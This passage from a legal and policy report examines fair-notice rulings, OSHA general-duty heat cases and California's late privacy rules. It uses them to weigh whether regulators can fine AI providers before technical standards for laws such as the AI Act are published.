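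The judges sided with General Electric on the fine. An agency may punish a company only if the company had notice of how the agency interpreted the regulations. The judges asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified "with 'ascertainable certainty'" what the agency expected by reading the regulations and the agency's other public statements. They took the phrase from a 1976 ruling on workplace safety.

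The EPA's reading failed this test for several reasons. In ordinary English, "disposal" doesn't include cleaning a solvent for reuse. Another section of the rules seemed to allow processing "for purposes of disposal". In 1984 an EPA regional office had told a different company that it could distil without further approval. In its original complaint, the EPA relied on the wrong paragraph of its own rule, and it was still relying on that paragraph in court.

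The judges cancelled the fine and the finding of a violation, and barred the EPA from holding the episode against General Electric in later cases. But they left the EPA's reading of the rule in place. If the agency had merely told the company to follow that reading, they wrote, "this case would be over". The EPA could enforce the rule from then on because the company, and anyone else who followed the case, now knew how the agency read it.

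A letter can also give notice. The D.C. Circuit explained that if an agency tells a company it needs a permit and the company carries on without one, the court will uphold a finding of liability as long as the agency's reading of the rule is permissible. The EPA wrote to General Electric in April 1987, but warned only that distillation might need a permit. It gave a definite answer on 1 October, after the company had stopped distilling. A regulator can therefore give an individual company fair notice without publishing a standard, but the notice has to be specific.

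The judges also described an earlier PCB case, *Rollins Environmental Services v. EPA* (1991). The court in that case left the violation on the company's record but cancelled the $25,000 fine, because the statute required the EPA to consider how blameworthy the company was. Legislators who don't want to choose between fining and waiting can write a clause like that. The AI Act similarly requires authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they fine the provider of a high-risk system.

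### ExxonMobil and the duty to consider risks

In March 2013 ExxonMobil's Pegasus pipeline burst near Mayflower, Arkansas, and spilled several thousand barrels of crude oil. The federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration found nine violations and fined the company $2.6 million.

Most of the case was about the meaning of "consider". The regulator's rules require an operator to decide which stretches of pipe to inspect first, and the operator "must consider" a list of risk factors such as leak history and how the pipe was made. The Pegasus line contained an old type of steel pipe with a known weakness along its seams. If a stretch of this pipe was "susceptible" to seam failure, the operator had to inspect it with a method that could assess seams. The rules gave no method for deciding whether a stretch was susceptible.

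The regulator had commissioned a technical report in 2004 that contained a decision tree for judging whether a pipeline was susceptible to seam failure. ExxonMobil followed the tree and hired one of the report's authors to help. In a pressure test in 2005 and 2006, the pipeline's seams failed eleven times, but laboratory analysis found neither of the two causes that the tree treats as signs of susceptibility. The company concluded that the pipe was not susceptible, and concluded the same in several later reviews. After the spill, the regulator called that conclusion unreasonable.

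In *ExxonMobil Pipeline Company v. United States Department of Transportation* (2017), the Fifth Circuit cancelled five of the nine violations and their penalties. It held that a duty to "consider" risks requires a careful, good-faith process but does not dictate what the operator must decide. The court refused to treat the spill as proof of a poor process, because that would make operators liable for every leak of this kind.

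They gave fair notice as a second and independent reason. The regulator had put the report on its website and in its enforcement manual, and had never warned operators against using the tree. (One of the three judges thought the rule was ambiguous, but he agreed that ExxonMobil had lacked notice.)

Four violations survived, three of which ExxonMobil did not contest. Two of those three concerned how quickly it had to find and deal with problems after an inspection. The fourth violation was a false record. In 2011 the company entered in its risk software that it had successfully run a crack-detecting tool through the pipe, although it had not. It ran the tool about two years late. The judges upheld this violation because the rules require operators to follow their own written programme.

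The judges sent the $783,300 penalty for the false record back to the regulator, which had set it partly on the theory that the false answer helped cause the spill. But the tool eventually ran shortly before the rupture and did not detect the defect.

On this reasoning, a regulator enforcing a risk-management duty without a standard could fine our forty-person company for having no risk plan, for recording an age test it never ran, or for ignoring its own procedure. It would have trouble fining the company for deciding, after careful testing, that a four-point gap was acceptable, even if that decision later turned out to be wrong. The California and New York laws on frontier AI mostly cover the first kind of failure, since they penalise developers for departing from their own frameworks.

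The comparison with Article 9 of the AI Act is limited because Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, not just to consider them. A regulator would therefore have more text to rely on than the pipeline regulator had.

The ruling should also make regulators careful about what they endorse. Apart from the tree, the 2004 report included a sentence under which any stretch of pipe with a seam failure counted as susceptible. The regulator cited that sentence, but the judges held that ExxonMobil was entitled to rely on the tree. A regulator that publishes a stopgap method may have to withdraw it publicly before fining anyone who used it.

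### A second pipeline case in 2026

The Fifth Circuit returned to the subject on 20 May 2026 in *Florida Gas Transmission Company v. United States Department of Transportation*. A gas pipeline built in 1959 had burst in 2020, and the fire burned about 51,500 square feet of land without injuring anyone. The regulator fined the owner for inspecting the line in 2019 with a less sensitive tool than it needed. The rules required a more suitable tool if the line had already suffered a seam failure, but the regulator couldn't prove one. That left only the duty to consider risks, and the judges followed the 2017 ruling.

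The regulator had also fined the company for missing records of past operating pressure. It relied on a paragraph that explains how to calculate a pipeline's maximum pressure and does not mention records. A different paragraph does require records, but operators that lack them have deadlines between 2028 and 2035 for re-establishing the maximum pressure. The judges would not let the regulator use the first paragraph as a "backdoor records rule".

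Under that part of the ruling, if the rules give companies until 2028 to do something, a regulator in this court can't fine them earlier by finding the same duty in a provision with no deadline. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind the court in later cases. Even so, Beatty Wozniak (2026), an energy law firm, counts it among a growing number of Fifth Circuit rulings against the regulator's broad readings of its rules.

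### Wyndham and a law without data-security standards

Hackers broke into the computer systems of the hotel company Wyndham Worldwide three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, they stole payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued Wyndham under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. The agency had no rule specifying what data security a hotel company needed, and Wyndham argued that it could not have known which precautions the law required.

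In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit let the case go ahead, reasoning that the notice a company can demand depends on who decides what the law means. When courts defer to an agency, the agency may choose any reasonable reading, including one stricter than the best reading, and may change it after an election. Companies can't easily predict that, so they are entitled to know the agency's interpretation with ascertainable certainty. When a court interprets a statute itself, it looks for the best reading by familiar methods that a company's lawyers can use in advance, so the company is entitled only to notice of what the statute means.

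Wyndham weakened its own position by insisting, seven times by the court's count, that no FTC document on data security deserved deference. The judges therefore had to interpret the statute themselves, and the company could no longer complain that the FTC had kept its interpretation unclear.

A business regulation gives too little notice of its meaning only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The judges thought this test was far from precise but good enough. They acknowledged that some cases would be borderline, but said a company need only be able to foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful.

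The FTC's allegations against Wyndham did not describe a borderline case. The agency said that at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password, and that the network had no firewalls at all at critical points. The judges wrote that the company was certainly on notice after the second break-in. The ranking company would be in a similar position if it knew about its age gap and did nothing. If it had worked hard and cut the gap to four points, it would have a much better argument.

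The FTC's earlier documents helped to show what Wyndham could have foreseen. In a 2007 guidebook, the FTC had recommended encryption, firewalls and strong passwords, though it did not claim that the law required any particular measure. The judges also found that all the main allegations in the complaint against Wyndham closely matched those in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor. They gave little weight to the settlements in such cases because the companies had admitted nothing and had only promised to do certain things in future.

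The judges also had doubts about relying on FTC complaints. They wrote that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read them, and the FTC could not name an occasion when it had told the public to do so. But Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of the complaints.

This lets a regulator build up notice case by case, although the first company it pursues gets less notice than later ones. The ruling doesn't settle what notice a fine would need. The judges were deciding whether to dismiss the case at an early stage, so they assumed the FTC's allegations were true. They also did not know what remedy, if any, the trial court would impose, and they noted that laws with "quasi-criminal penalties" may have to be clearer.

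### LabMD and orders too vague to enforce

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit explained that the FTC may seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule or that violates a final order against it. It may also seek them from a company that knowingly does what the FTC has already ruled unfair in someone else's case, though that company can still argue that the practice isn't unfair.

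The FTC can, however, go straight to a judge for an order to stop the practice. Congress therefore let the duty apply from the start but delayed fines until there was something more specific than the word "unfair". It set no date for fines to begin, and the FTC can end the delay by writing a rule or winning a case.

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager's computer had a music-sharing program, against company policy, and the program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people to outsiders. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The order would have run for at least twenty years.

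The judges threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it did not make clear what would breach it. They imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of leaving out a precaution, and two equally qualified experts disagreeing about whether a reasonable programme needs it. Nothing in the order would help the court choose between them. At the time, a breach could cost up to $41,484 a day, or about $4.1 million over 100 days, and the judges thought imposing such sums under an imprecise order might violate due process.

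The judges objected to an order that repeated a broad duty and attached daily fines to it. An order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would probably have been specific enough. The judges assumed that the laboratory's poor security was unfair, so they did not decide whether "unfair" or "reasonable" is too vague for a statute.

American rulings don't apply in South Korea, but its ministry would face the same practical difficulty when issuing corrective orders under the country's AI law. If it ordered the ranking company to "manage its risks properly", the company still wouldn't know what to do. An order to bring the age gap below two points by June would be clear, but the ministry would have to choose the number that its guidelines left out.

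### Unpublished rules in the EU

On 25 September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded anyway, and they ordered him off the plane. A 2002 EU regulation publicly listed banned items, including baseball clubs and "similar instruments". The Commission had since adopted further measures in an annex that it never published, even though it had written that passengers needed clear information about the rules.

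The Austrian court hearing his case asked the EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, whether the annex could bind him. The judges did not know whether the annex had changed the public list, but held that it could not impose obligations on individuals either way, according to the court's press release, *A List of Articles Prohibited on Board Aeroplanes Cannot Be Enforced* (2009). They based this on legal certainty in their judgment, *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), meaning that people must be able to find out "unequivocally" what their obligations are. Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the judges, had wanted to treat the whole implementing regulation as non-existent (*Advocaat-Generaal Sharpston* (2008)).

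The European Court of Justice had been just as strict in *Skoma-Lux sro v Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007), a Czech customs case. It held that EU legislation not yet published in a new member state's language could not impose obligations on individuals there, even if they could have learned of it by other means. In the American cases, a clear letter from the agency can be enough notice.

*Heinrich* is of limited help to a company waiting for a standard. In that case the Commission had written rules and kept them from the public. The AI Act is public and the missing standards are optional, so a company can't claim that binding rules were hidden from it. The ruling would help if an authority fined the ranking company for exceeding a limit found only in an internal checklist or a draft standard.

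Standards that companies have to buy fall between published and unpublished rules. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the court considered a tobacco law that required certain measuring methods of the International Organization for Standardization without printing them in the Official Journal. It held that the methods could not bind the general public but could bind cigarette manufacturers, which had access to the official text.

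### Broad wording and EU fines

Article 49 of the Charter sets out the principle of legality, which bars convictions for acts that were not offences when committed and penalties heavier than those that applied at the time. The article refers to criminal offences, and EU competition law describes its fines as non-criminal, but EU courts apply the principle to those fines anyway. They would probably do the same for AI Act fines, which can also reach a percentage of worldwide turnover.

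Competition law is a good test because its wording is very broad. It bans agreements that restrict competition, and companies that break the ban can be fined up to 10% of their turnover. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) the court held that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs a lawyer to work out its consequences, particularly when the company is carrying on a professional activity.

The court took this further in *AC-Treuhand* (2015). A Swiss consultancy had organised meetings and kept records for cartels of chemical producers without selling any chemicals itself. At the time, no EU court had ruled that such a helper could be liable. The court upheld the consultancy's fines, reasoning that it could have foreseen its liability with proper advice.

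This case law would be of little help to a large AI developer that published no summary of its training data and argued that "sufficiently detailed" is unclear. The ranking company's four-point gap is a harder case. The consultancy should have suspected that helping a cartel was wrong, but even a good lawyer could not tell from the word "acceptable" whether the ranking company's limit is two points or five.

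*Dansk Rørindustri* also bears on whether the Commission can fine AI developers for breaches that ended before August 2026. The companies in that case objected that the Commission had raised its usual level of fines after their conduct. The court answered that they should have expected increases up to the legal maximum. This gives the Commission little support, because the reasoning is hard to apply to a year in which it had no power to fine.

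### How far Loper Bright changes the American rules

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a reading that is not the best "is not permissible" (quoted in Kezele, 2026, *Loper Bright 2.0*). An agency's view can still persuade a judge, and the Court asked for "due respect" towards the executive branch's interpretations (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026, *A New Age Dawns on First Street*).

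*General Electric* and *ExxonMobil* concerned agencies' readings of their own regulations, while *Loper Bright* concerned statutes. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court had narrowed deference on regulations to rules that are still ambiguous after a court has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. In *Florida Gas*, the Fifth Circuit cited *Loper Bright* but declined to reconsider deference on regulations because neither side had argued that the rules were ambiguous. The ascertainable certainty test therefore still applies when an agency fines someone under its own regulation.

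For statutes, *Loper Bright* may reduce the notice that companies can demand. The Third Circuit justified the stricter test on the ground that deference makes the law hard to predict. If courts no longer defer, that justification no longer applies, and a company facing a broadly worded statute may get only the weak protection that Wyndham got. This is an inference from the Third Circuit's 2015 reasoning, and courts have not yet settled the question.

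In return, companies no longer lose to an agency's surprising reading of a statute merely because it is plausible. A meaning that no careful reader would have found is unlikely to be the best one, so in a dispute over a statute, a company in General Electric's position should now often defeat both the agency's reading and the fine.

The Supreme Court accepted a large exception for cases where Congress chooses to give an agency discretion, and mentioned statutes that use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Duties to manage risk tend to use such words. If Congress has left an agency to define them, courts will still respect the agency's choice within limits, and the argument for stricter notice of that choice should still hold.

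Agencies have had mixed results in court so far. In 2025, the D.C. Circuit upheld the federal energy regulator's reading of a statute without relying on Chevron, after earlier upholding the same reading under Chevron, according to the newsletter Recasting Regulations. But the Eighth Circuit rejected the Federal Reserve's 21-cent cap on debit card fees, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that campaigns against broad agency power.

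The card-fee ruling also shows that a court can strike down a published number years after companies have adapted to it. May and Myers (2026) record in *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* that the Supreme Court has made such late challenges easier by changing when the time limit for suing starts to run. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Court also held that trial judges don't have to follow a federal agency's interpretation of a statute in a civil enforcement case, even when the interpretation favours the defendant. A company that waits for the regulator's view before spending money still risks a court disagreeing with that view.

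State courts are deciding whether to follow *Loper Bright*, which matters for the AI laws of Texas, Colorado, California and New York. Craig (2025) argues that the ruling is generally not relevant to state administrative law, and says Hawaii's supreme court strongly condemned it. Taylor, Nolette and Frey (2026), in *State Attorneys General Will Dominate Post-Chevron Litigation*, expect the end of *Chevron* to eventually change administrative law dramatically across the states.

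### Where legislators still have a choice

None of these courts required a regulator to publish a technical standard before fining anyone. They looked at what a particular company did and what it could have known. Suppose that a federal law in the United States required the ranking company to document its risks and keep them acceptable, and that no standard existed. The rulings suggest roughly these results, though no court has decided such a case:

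| What the company did | Would a fine survive in court? |
|---|---|
| Kept no record of its risks | Very likely, because the statute plainly requires one |
| Recorded an age test that it never ran | Very likely, as with ExxonMobil's false answer |
| Tested properly, found a four-point gap and wrote down why it accepted it | Doubtful |
| Kept the four-point gap after the regulator told it in writing to get below two | Probably, if the court agrees that the law allows a two-point limit |

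A legislature that pauses all fines until the standard is ready therefore gives up the first two kinds of penalty, though the courts don't require it to. It could instead pause only the fines that depend on the missing detail. Judges already have to make this distinction when a company appeals.

Companies can't count on the courts to postpone enforcement generally. In 2024 a California appeal court refused a one-year delay in enforcing privacy rules that had been issued late, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court rejected e-cigarette makers' main complaint, that their regulator had changed its requirements without warning.

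The courts also protect companies less well than a statutory start date for penalties would. They can cancel a fine, but they won't necessarily stop a regulator from ordering a company to change or withdraw its product in the meantime, and they don't refund what a company spent because it guessed the standard wrong. They are also slow. The EPA filed its complaint against General Electric on 12 May 1989, and a court cancelled the company's $25,000 fine six years later. General Electric could afford to fight that long over a small sum, but a firm of forty people would probably have paid.

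## Workplace heat: penalties under a general duty while the standard is missing

For more than fifty years, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has been able to fine American employers for dangers that no published standard covers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 directed OSHA to write detailed standards. Congress expected gaps, so it included the general duty clause, which requires every employer to keep its workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

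OSHA has never issued a heat standard, so it has to use the general duty clause when heat makes workers ill or kills them (Arbury, Jacklitsch and colleagues, 2014, *Heat Illness and Death Among Workers*).

### What the agency has to prove

An employer that contests a fine gets a hearing before a judge. Either side can then ask for review by the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a three-member body independent of OSHA. Under the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove four things:

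- A condition in the workplace presented a hazard, meaning a significant risk of harm.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA doesn't have to show that an accident was likely, only that an accident would probably be serious.
- A feasible and effective way to remove or materially reduce the hazard existed.

OSHA must also show that the employer knew of the conditions or could have found out with reasonable care.

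A specific standard makes the case much shorter. OSHA has to prove that the standard applied, that the employer didn't meet it, that workers were exposed, and that the employer knew or should have known. The agency already argued about how serious the danger is and what can be done about it when it wrote the standard.

Without a heat standard, OSHA can use voluntary documents as evidence. A trade association's warning may help show that the industry recognised a danger, and its advice may help show that a remedy is feasible. For heat, a federal research institute publishes recommended limits based on both the temperature and how hard people are working (Tustin, Lamson and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of Occupational Exposure Limits for Heat Stress in Outdoor Workers*). The limits are lower for people who are not used to heat or whose clothes trap it. Exceeding them does not in itself break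 the law, but it would make it harder for an employer to claim that nobody knew of the danger.

### A death on a roof in Ohio

A.H. Sturgill Roofing had 36 employees, according to the review commission's page *Commission Issues Decision in A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc*, so it was about the size of our hiring-software company. On 1 August 2012, Sturgill's crew was replacing the flat roof of a bank in Miamisburg, Ohio. One crew member was a 60-year-old temporary worker on his first day. He had spent the previous three years working nights in an air-conditioned printing plant, and he had congestive heart failure, which the company didn't know.

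The foreman gave the man the lightest job, pushing cut-up roofing off the edge into a dumpster. He showed him the water and the shade and told him he could take breaks. The foreman noticed that the man was dressed entirely in black but said nothing. The man collapsed at about 11:40 a.m. The hospital measured his body temperature at 105.4°F, and he died three weeks later.

OSHA proposed penalties of $8,820 for two violations, one of the general duty clause and one of a training rule. A judge upheld both, but in *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc.* (2019), the commission threw them out by two votes to one.

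Much of the argument was about how hot the roof had been. The weather readings came from an airport two miles away. The National Weather Service combines temperature and humidity into a heat index, a measure of how hot it feels, and sorts the results into four bands, from "caution" to "extreme danger". The people who judged the case put the same morning in three different bands:

| Who made the estimate | Highest heat index | Band |
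|---|---|---|
| Majority, from the airport readings alone | 85°F | Caution |
| OSHA's medical expert, adding 7.5 degrees for sunshine | 92.5°F | Extreme caution |
| Dissenting commissioner, adding the foreman's guess that the roof was 10 degrees hotter | 95°F | Extreme caution |
| Judge, adding 15 degrees to the air temperature for sunshine | No figure given | Danger |

According to the weather service's chart, full sun can add "up to" 15 degrees, but the chart gives no method for choosing a number, and OSHA's expert didn't explain how he chose his. The majority therefore added nothing for sun. That left two hours in the lowest band, "caution," which they held does not amount to a significant risk. They also refused to treat the death as proof of a hazard, much as the Fifth Circuit had refused to treat ExxonMobil's oil spill as proof that the company had assessed its risks badly.

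OSHA also failed to prove that the company had left out a feasible remedy. The majority read the five measures OSHA had listed as alternatives, any one of which was enough. OSHA's lawyer had agreed with this reading more than once at the hearing before changing his answer. The majority found no proof that the company had fallen short on three of the measures: easing new workers in, watching for symptoms and giving rest breaks. It also noted that OSHA never said how much the company should have cut the man's time on the roof.

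Cynthia Attwood, the dissenting commissioner, answered that OSHA had published a figure. OSHA advised starting new workers at half the normal workload and time in the heat, and building up to the full amount by the fifth day. She also doubted that a temporary worker on his first day would risk asking for extra breaks.

Her view of the facts seems more realistic, but the disagreement shows how little a voluntary document can settle. The company also used heat-safety leaflets from the National Roofing Contractors Association in its own training. The majority did not accept these as proof that roofers would have seen danger in that morning's weather, because the leaflets contained a general warning about heat but did not specify when it becomes dangerous. They also worried that using such leaflets against employers would discourage trade associations from writing them. James Sullivan, one of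 the majority, added that many roofing firms don't belong to the association.

### "Gotcha"

The majority wrote that OSHA's failure to prove a hazard illustrated "the difficulty in addressing this issue in the absence of an OSHA standard". In a footnote, they said the general duty clause was meant as a stopgap until OSHA could write standards, but had become more of a "gotcha" that often left employers confused.

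Heather MacDougall, the commission's chairman, went further in a separate opinion. She thought a charge of exposing workers to "excessive heat" did not give fair notice, because an employer could not tell what temperature was excessive or how to measure it.

The ruling did not stop OSHA from using the clause for heat. Some experts told Business Insurance that the result depended on a very specific set of facts (*OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners*). OSHA had won a heat case before a judge in 2012, against the firm Post Buckley Schuh & Jernigan, according to the National Insulation Association's *Heat Stress and the General Duty Clause* (2012).

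The training charge against Sturgill shows that a published rule may not solve the problem by itself. OSHA brought the charge under an existing rule that required employers to instruct each worker in recognising and avoiding unsafe conditions. That wording is nearly as open as the general duty, and OSHA still had to show what a "reasonably prudent employer" would have taught. It lost partly because it never answered the company's argument on that point.

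### A case the agency won

Four days later, the same commission upheld a general duty citation in *Secretary of Labor v. Integra Health Management, Inc.* (2019). Integra sent "service coordinators" to the homes of people with chronic conditions, often mental illness, to help them get medical care. In December 2012, a client with schizophrenia stabbed a 25-year-old coordinator nine times, and she died that day. The client had served about 15 years in prison, partly for violent crimes, but neither she nor the company knew that. After her first visit, she had reported that she was uncomfortable being alone with him in his home.

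No OSHA standard covered workplace violence. Integra argued that nobody can predict a crime by an outsider, but the commission held that the danger came directly from the work.

Much of the evidence that Integra recognised the hazard came from its own training material. One set of slides, titled "Screening the Dangerous Member", advised coordinators to ask about past violence, but Integra neither required them to do so nor checked clients' backgrounds itself. Supervisors also knew that some clients had violent histories, and other coordinators had reported threats. OSHA's expert, a specialist in social workers' safety, testified that better information about clients and a second person on early visits would help. By the time of the hearing, Integra had started background checks.

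The commission could decide this case without asking how much violence is too much. With heat, OSHA had to show where the danger began, because every summer roof is hot to some extent. A regulator would face the same difficulty with the ranking company's age gap, which is also a matter of degree.

Using a company's own safety material as evidence could make companies reluctant to write anything down. The commission reduces this risk a little by hesitating to treat an employer's precautions alone as proof that it recognised a hazard. Texas's AI law instead gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own testing.

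Sullivan voted against the agency in the heat case and for it here, but still had doubts about its method. He wrote that when OSHA publishes guidance to make up for the clause's vagueness, the guidance effectively becomes mandatory, even though the public never had a formal chance to comment on it.

### More than seven years to write a standard

The obvious remedy is for OSHA to write the standard, but it issues standards slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the OSHA standards it examined, issued between 1981 and 2010, took between 15 months and 19 years, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed additional procedural steps, changing priorities and strict court review of OSHA's rules.

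OSHA cited Sturgill in January 2013 and lost the case in February 2019. If it had started writing a heat standard on the day of the citation and taken the average time, it would have finished in 2020, about a year after losing. The general duty clause is faster than rule-writing only when employers don't contest the fine. An employer who contests in good faith doesn't have to correct the hazard until the commission's final order.

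People can die while an agency is writing a standard. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, described factory explosions caused by combustible dust. Federal investigators recommended a standard, and two years later a sugar dust explosion killed 14 workers at a refinery in Georgia.

OSHA finally proposed a heat standard in August 2024. The standard would require employers to prepare a safety plan that takes effect at a heat index of 80°F, with additional measures above 90°F, as Garza (2026) reported in *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*. It would also require them to acclimatise workers.

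In the Ohio case, airport readings had passed 80°F by about ten in the morning, nearly two hours before the man collapsed on the roof, so nobody would have needed an expert to say whether the plan should have been in effect. The parties could still have argued about the 90°F measures, since the roof was probably hotter than the airport. OSHA says a heat standard "would more clearly set forth enforceable employer obligations", according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026).

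The standard may not arrive soon. *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (AIHA, 2026) reports that OSHA planned a supplemental proposal for December 2026 and "final action" for October 2027. In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill to forbid this standard or "any substantially similar standard" (quoted in Aggregates and Mining Today, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and the Democrats, who voted against it in committee, are about to control both houses.

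The general duty clause remains OSHA's main tool for heat. Occupational Health & Safety reports that the agency revised its heat inspection programme in April 2026 and will run it through 2031. According to the law firm Sidley's *Hot Off the Press* (2026), inspections after a worker falls ill or dies still have priority, but it is less clear how often inspectors will come unannounced. The New York Times reported in August that OSHA was cutting back its heat inspections (excerpted in SEJ's *Trump OSHA Is Undoing Plans to Boost Workplace Heat Protections*, 2026).

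### California's standard worked once the state enforced it

A heat standard can add specific requirements, as California's did. After heat killed four farmworkers in the summer of 2005, the state issued an emergency rule and made it permanent in 2006 (Dean and McCallum, 2025, *The Effect of Heat Standards on Deaths Related to Outdoor Work*). Employers had to provide each worker with a quart of water per hour and access to shade, train everyone about heat illness, and write down their procedures.

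The final version of their study, *California's Heat Standard And Heat-Related Deaths Among Outdoor Workers* (2025), compared deaths from 1999 to 2020 in California with those in neighbouring Arizona, Nevada and Oregon, none of which had a heat standard at the time. The comparison is meant to remove the effect of hotter summers, which all four states experienced.

Suppose California and its neighbours started with the same death rate, and years later heat killed 15 of every million outdoor workers in the neighbouring states but 10 in California. The method would show a one-third reduction for California, even if its own rate had never fallen.

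The researchers found no improvement relative to neighbouring states in the first five years of California's heat standard. They say the state did not actively enforce it until 2010, according to Safety+Health's *California heat standard revisions and enforcement prevented deaths*. Deaths were 33% lower between 2010 and 2014, when enforcement increased. Lead author Dean's team estimates the later effect at 33% or more, which Michigan Public (2026) translates into several dozen lives saved a year.

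California also made the requirements stricter after it stepped up enforcement, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two. It compares one state with a standard to three without, so anything else that changed only in California around 2010 could distort the result. But the Workers Compensation Research Institute also found that the standard helped, reducing injuries on hot days in jobs such as construction and farming, as Insurance Journal reported in *Study Shows California Heat Standard Reduced Work Injuries on Hot Days* (2025). Heat illnesses make up only 20% to 25% of the injuries that heat causes, so counting heat deaths probably misses much of the benefit.

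Critics still think the standard is too weak. The environmental group NRDC says in *California Lessons for Federal & State Workplace Heat Rules* that the wording is vague, there are too few inspectors, and penalties are so low that some employers find it cheaper to break the rules.

Arizona, Nevada and Oregon had general duties throughout the study, so California's gain after 2010 was in addition to any effect of those duties. That doesn't prove that fining under a general duty is useless, because California's written standard also had no measurable effect until the state enforced it. OSHA may lawfully fine an employer before a standard exists, and it can win when the employer has ignored a specific danger that the employer's own staff had described. In a close case such as Sturgill's, OSHA spent six years trying to collect $8,820 and lost.

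## Late privacy rulebooks in California and France

A.H. Sturgill Roofing could contest the lack of a heat standard only after OSHA had fined it. Businesses in California sued before their privacy regulator could fine anyone, and asked a judge to postpone the date when penalties could begin. In France, campaigners sued to stop a delay that the privacy regulator had chosen to grant. The regulator won in both California and France.

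### Two dates in California's privacy law

Californian voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020. It expanded the state's 2018 privacy law and set up the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce the rules. The agency had until 1 July 2022 to adopt final regulations on 15 subjects. Most of the new duties applied from 1 January 2023, and enforcement could start on 1 July 2023, for violations from that day on. If the agency had met its deadline, companies would have had the rules six months before most of the duties applied and a year before any penalty.

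The agency admitted in February 2022 that it would miss its deadline because it lacked staff and resources, according to IAPP's *Court decision pushes CPRA regulations enforcement to March 2024*. It published its proposals on 8 July 2022, a week after the final versions were due. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 29 March 2023, nine months late. They covered only 12 of the 15 subjects, leaving out cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making. The agency promised not to enforce the law on those three subjects until it had adopted rules for them.

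For the other 12 subjects, companies now had about three months between the rules and the first possible penalty, roughly what New York City gave employers under its hiring law. The day after the approval, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group known as CalChamber, sued to delay all enforcement until a year after the agency had finished the complete set of rules. CalChamber argued that it would be unfair to enforce a law when businesses "don't even know what the rules are yet".

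Judge James Arguelles decided *California Chamber of Commerce v. California Privacy Protection Agency* shortly before enforcement was due to begin. He reasoned that "the voters intended there to be a gap" between final rules and enforcement, because they had approved an Act containing a date for each. He required the agency to wait 12 months from the final approval of each regulation before enforcing it, but didn't accept that the wait should start only when the whole set was complete. The older rules under the 2018 law stayed enforceable in the meantime.

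For the regulations approved on 29 March 2023, the competing readings led to these dates:

| Reading of the Act | Enforcement could start |
|---|---|
| The date in the text | 1 July 2023 |
| Judge Arguelles: a year after each regulation | 29 March 2024 |
| CalChamber: a year after the complete set | February 2025 at the earliest |

The last date is calculated as if the agency had finished the rules on the three missing subjects on the day the appeal court ruled, which it had not. Under CalChamber's reading, a company that refused to let people correct their records could have escaped a penalty because the rules on cybersecurity audits were unfinished. Arguelles avoided that problem by counting separately for each regulation.

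### What the appeal court looked for

In February 2024, a three-judge panel of the California Court of Appeal overturned the order in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024). To get such an order, CalChamber had to show that the agency had a clear duty to wait that left no room for judgement. The judges found no such duty in the Act, which set two calendar dates a year apart but did not say that the second would move if the agency missed the first. If the drafters and voters had wanted to make the second date depend on the first, the judges wrote, "they could have easily done so".

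The official guide sent to voters did not explain what the year was for. CalChamber said it was meant to give businesses time to adapt. The judges thought this was possible, but they also thought the year might have been meant to give the new agency time to hire staff, set up complaint procedures and help businesses understand their obligations. An agency that finishes its rules late might still be ready to enforce them on time. The Act's general aims didn't settle the question either, because they included both "clear guidance" for businesses and vigorous enforcement.

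California's legislators had already linked the start of enforcement to the publication of rules. In 2018 they barred the attorney general from enforcing the original privacy law until six months after publication of the final regulations or 1 July 2020, whichever came sooner. Late rules therefore could not postpone enforcement past 1 July. The state approved the final regulations in August 2020, so the attorney general could bring cases some weeks before they were final. The European Commission's first proposal for the high-risk AI rules had the same kind of backstop.

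A legislature that wants to guarantee companies a minimum period therefore has to write something like "twelve months after final approval or 1 July 2023, whichever is *later*". As with any date counted from publication, a slow agency would then postpone the penalties. Nobody had asked California voters whether they wanted that trade-off.

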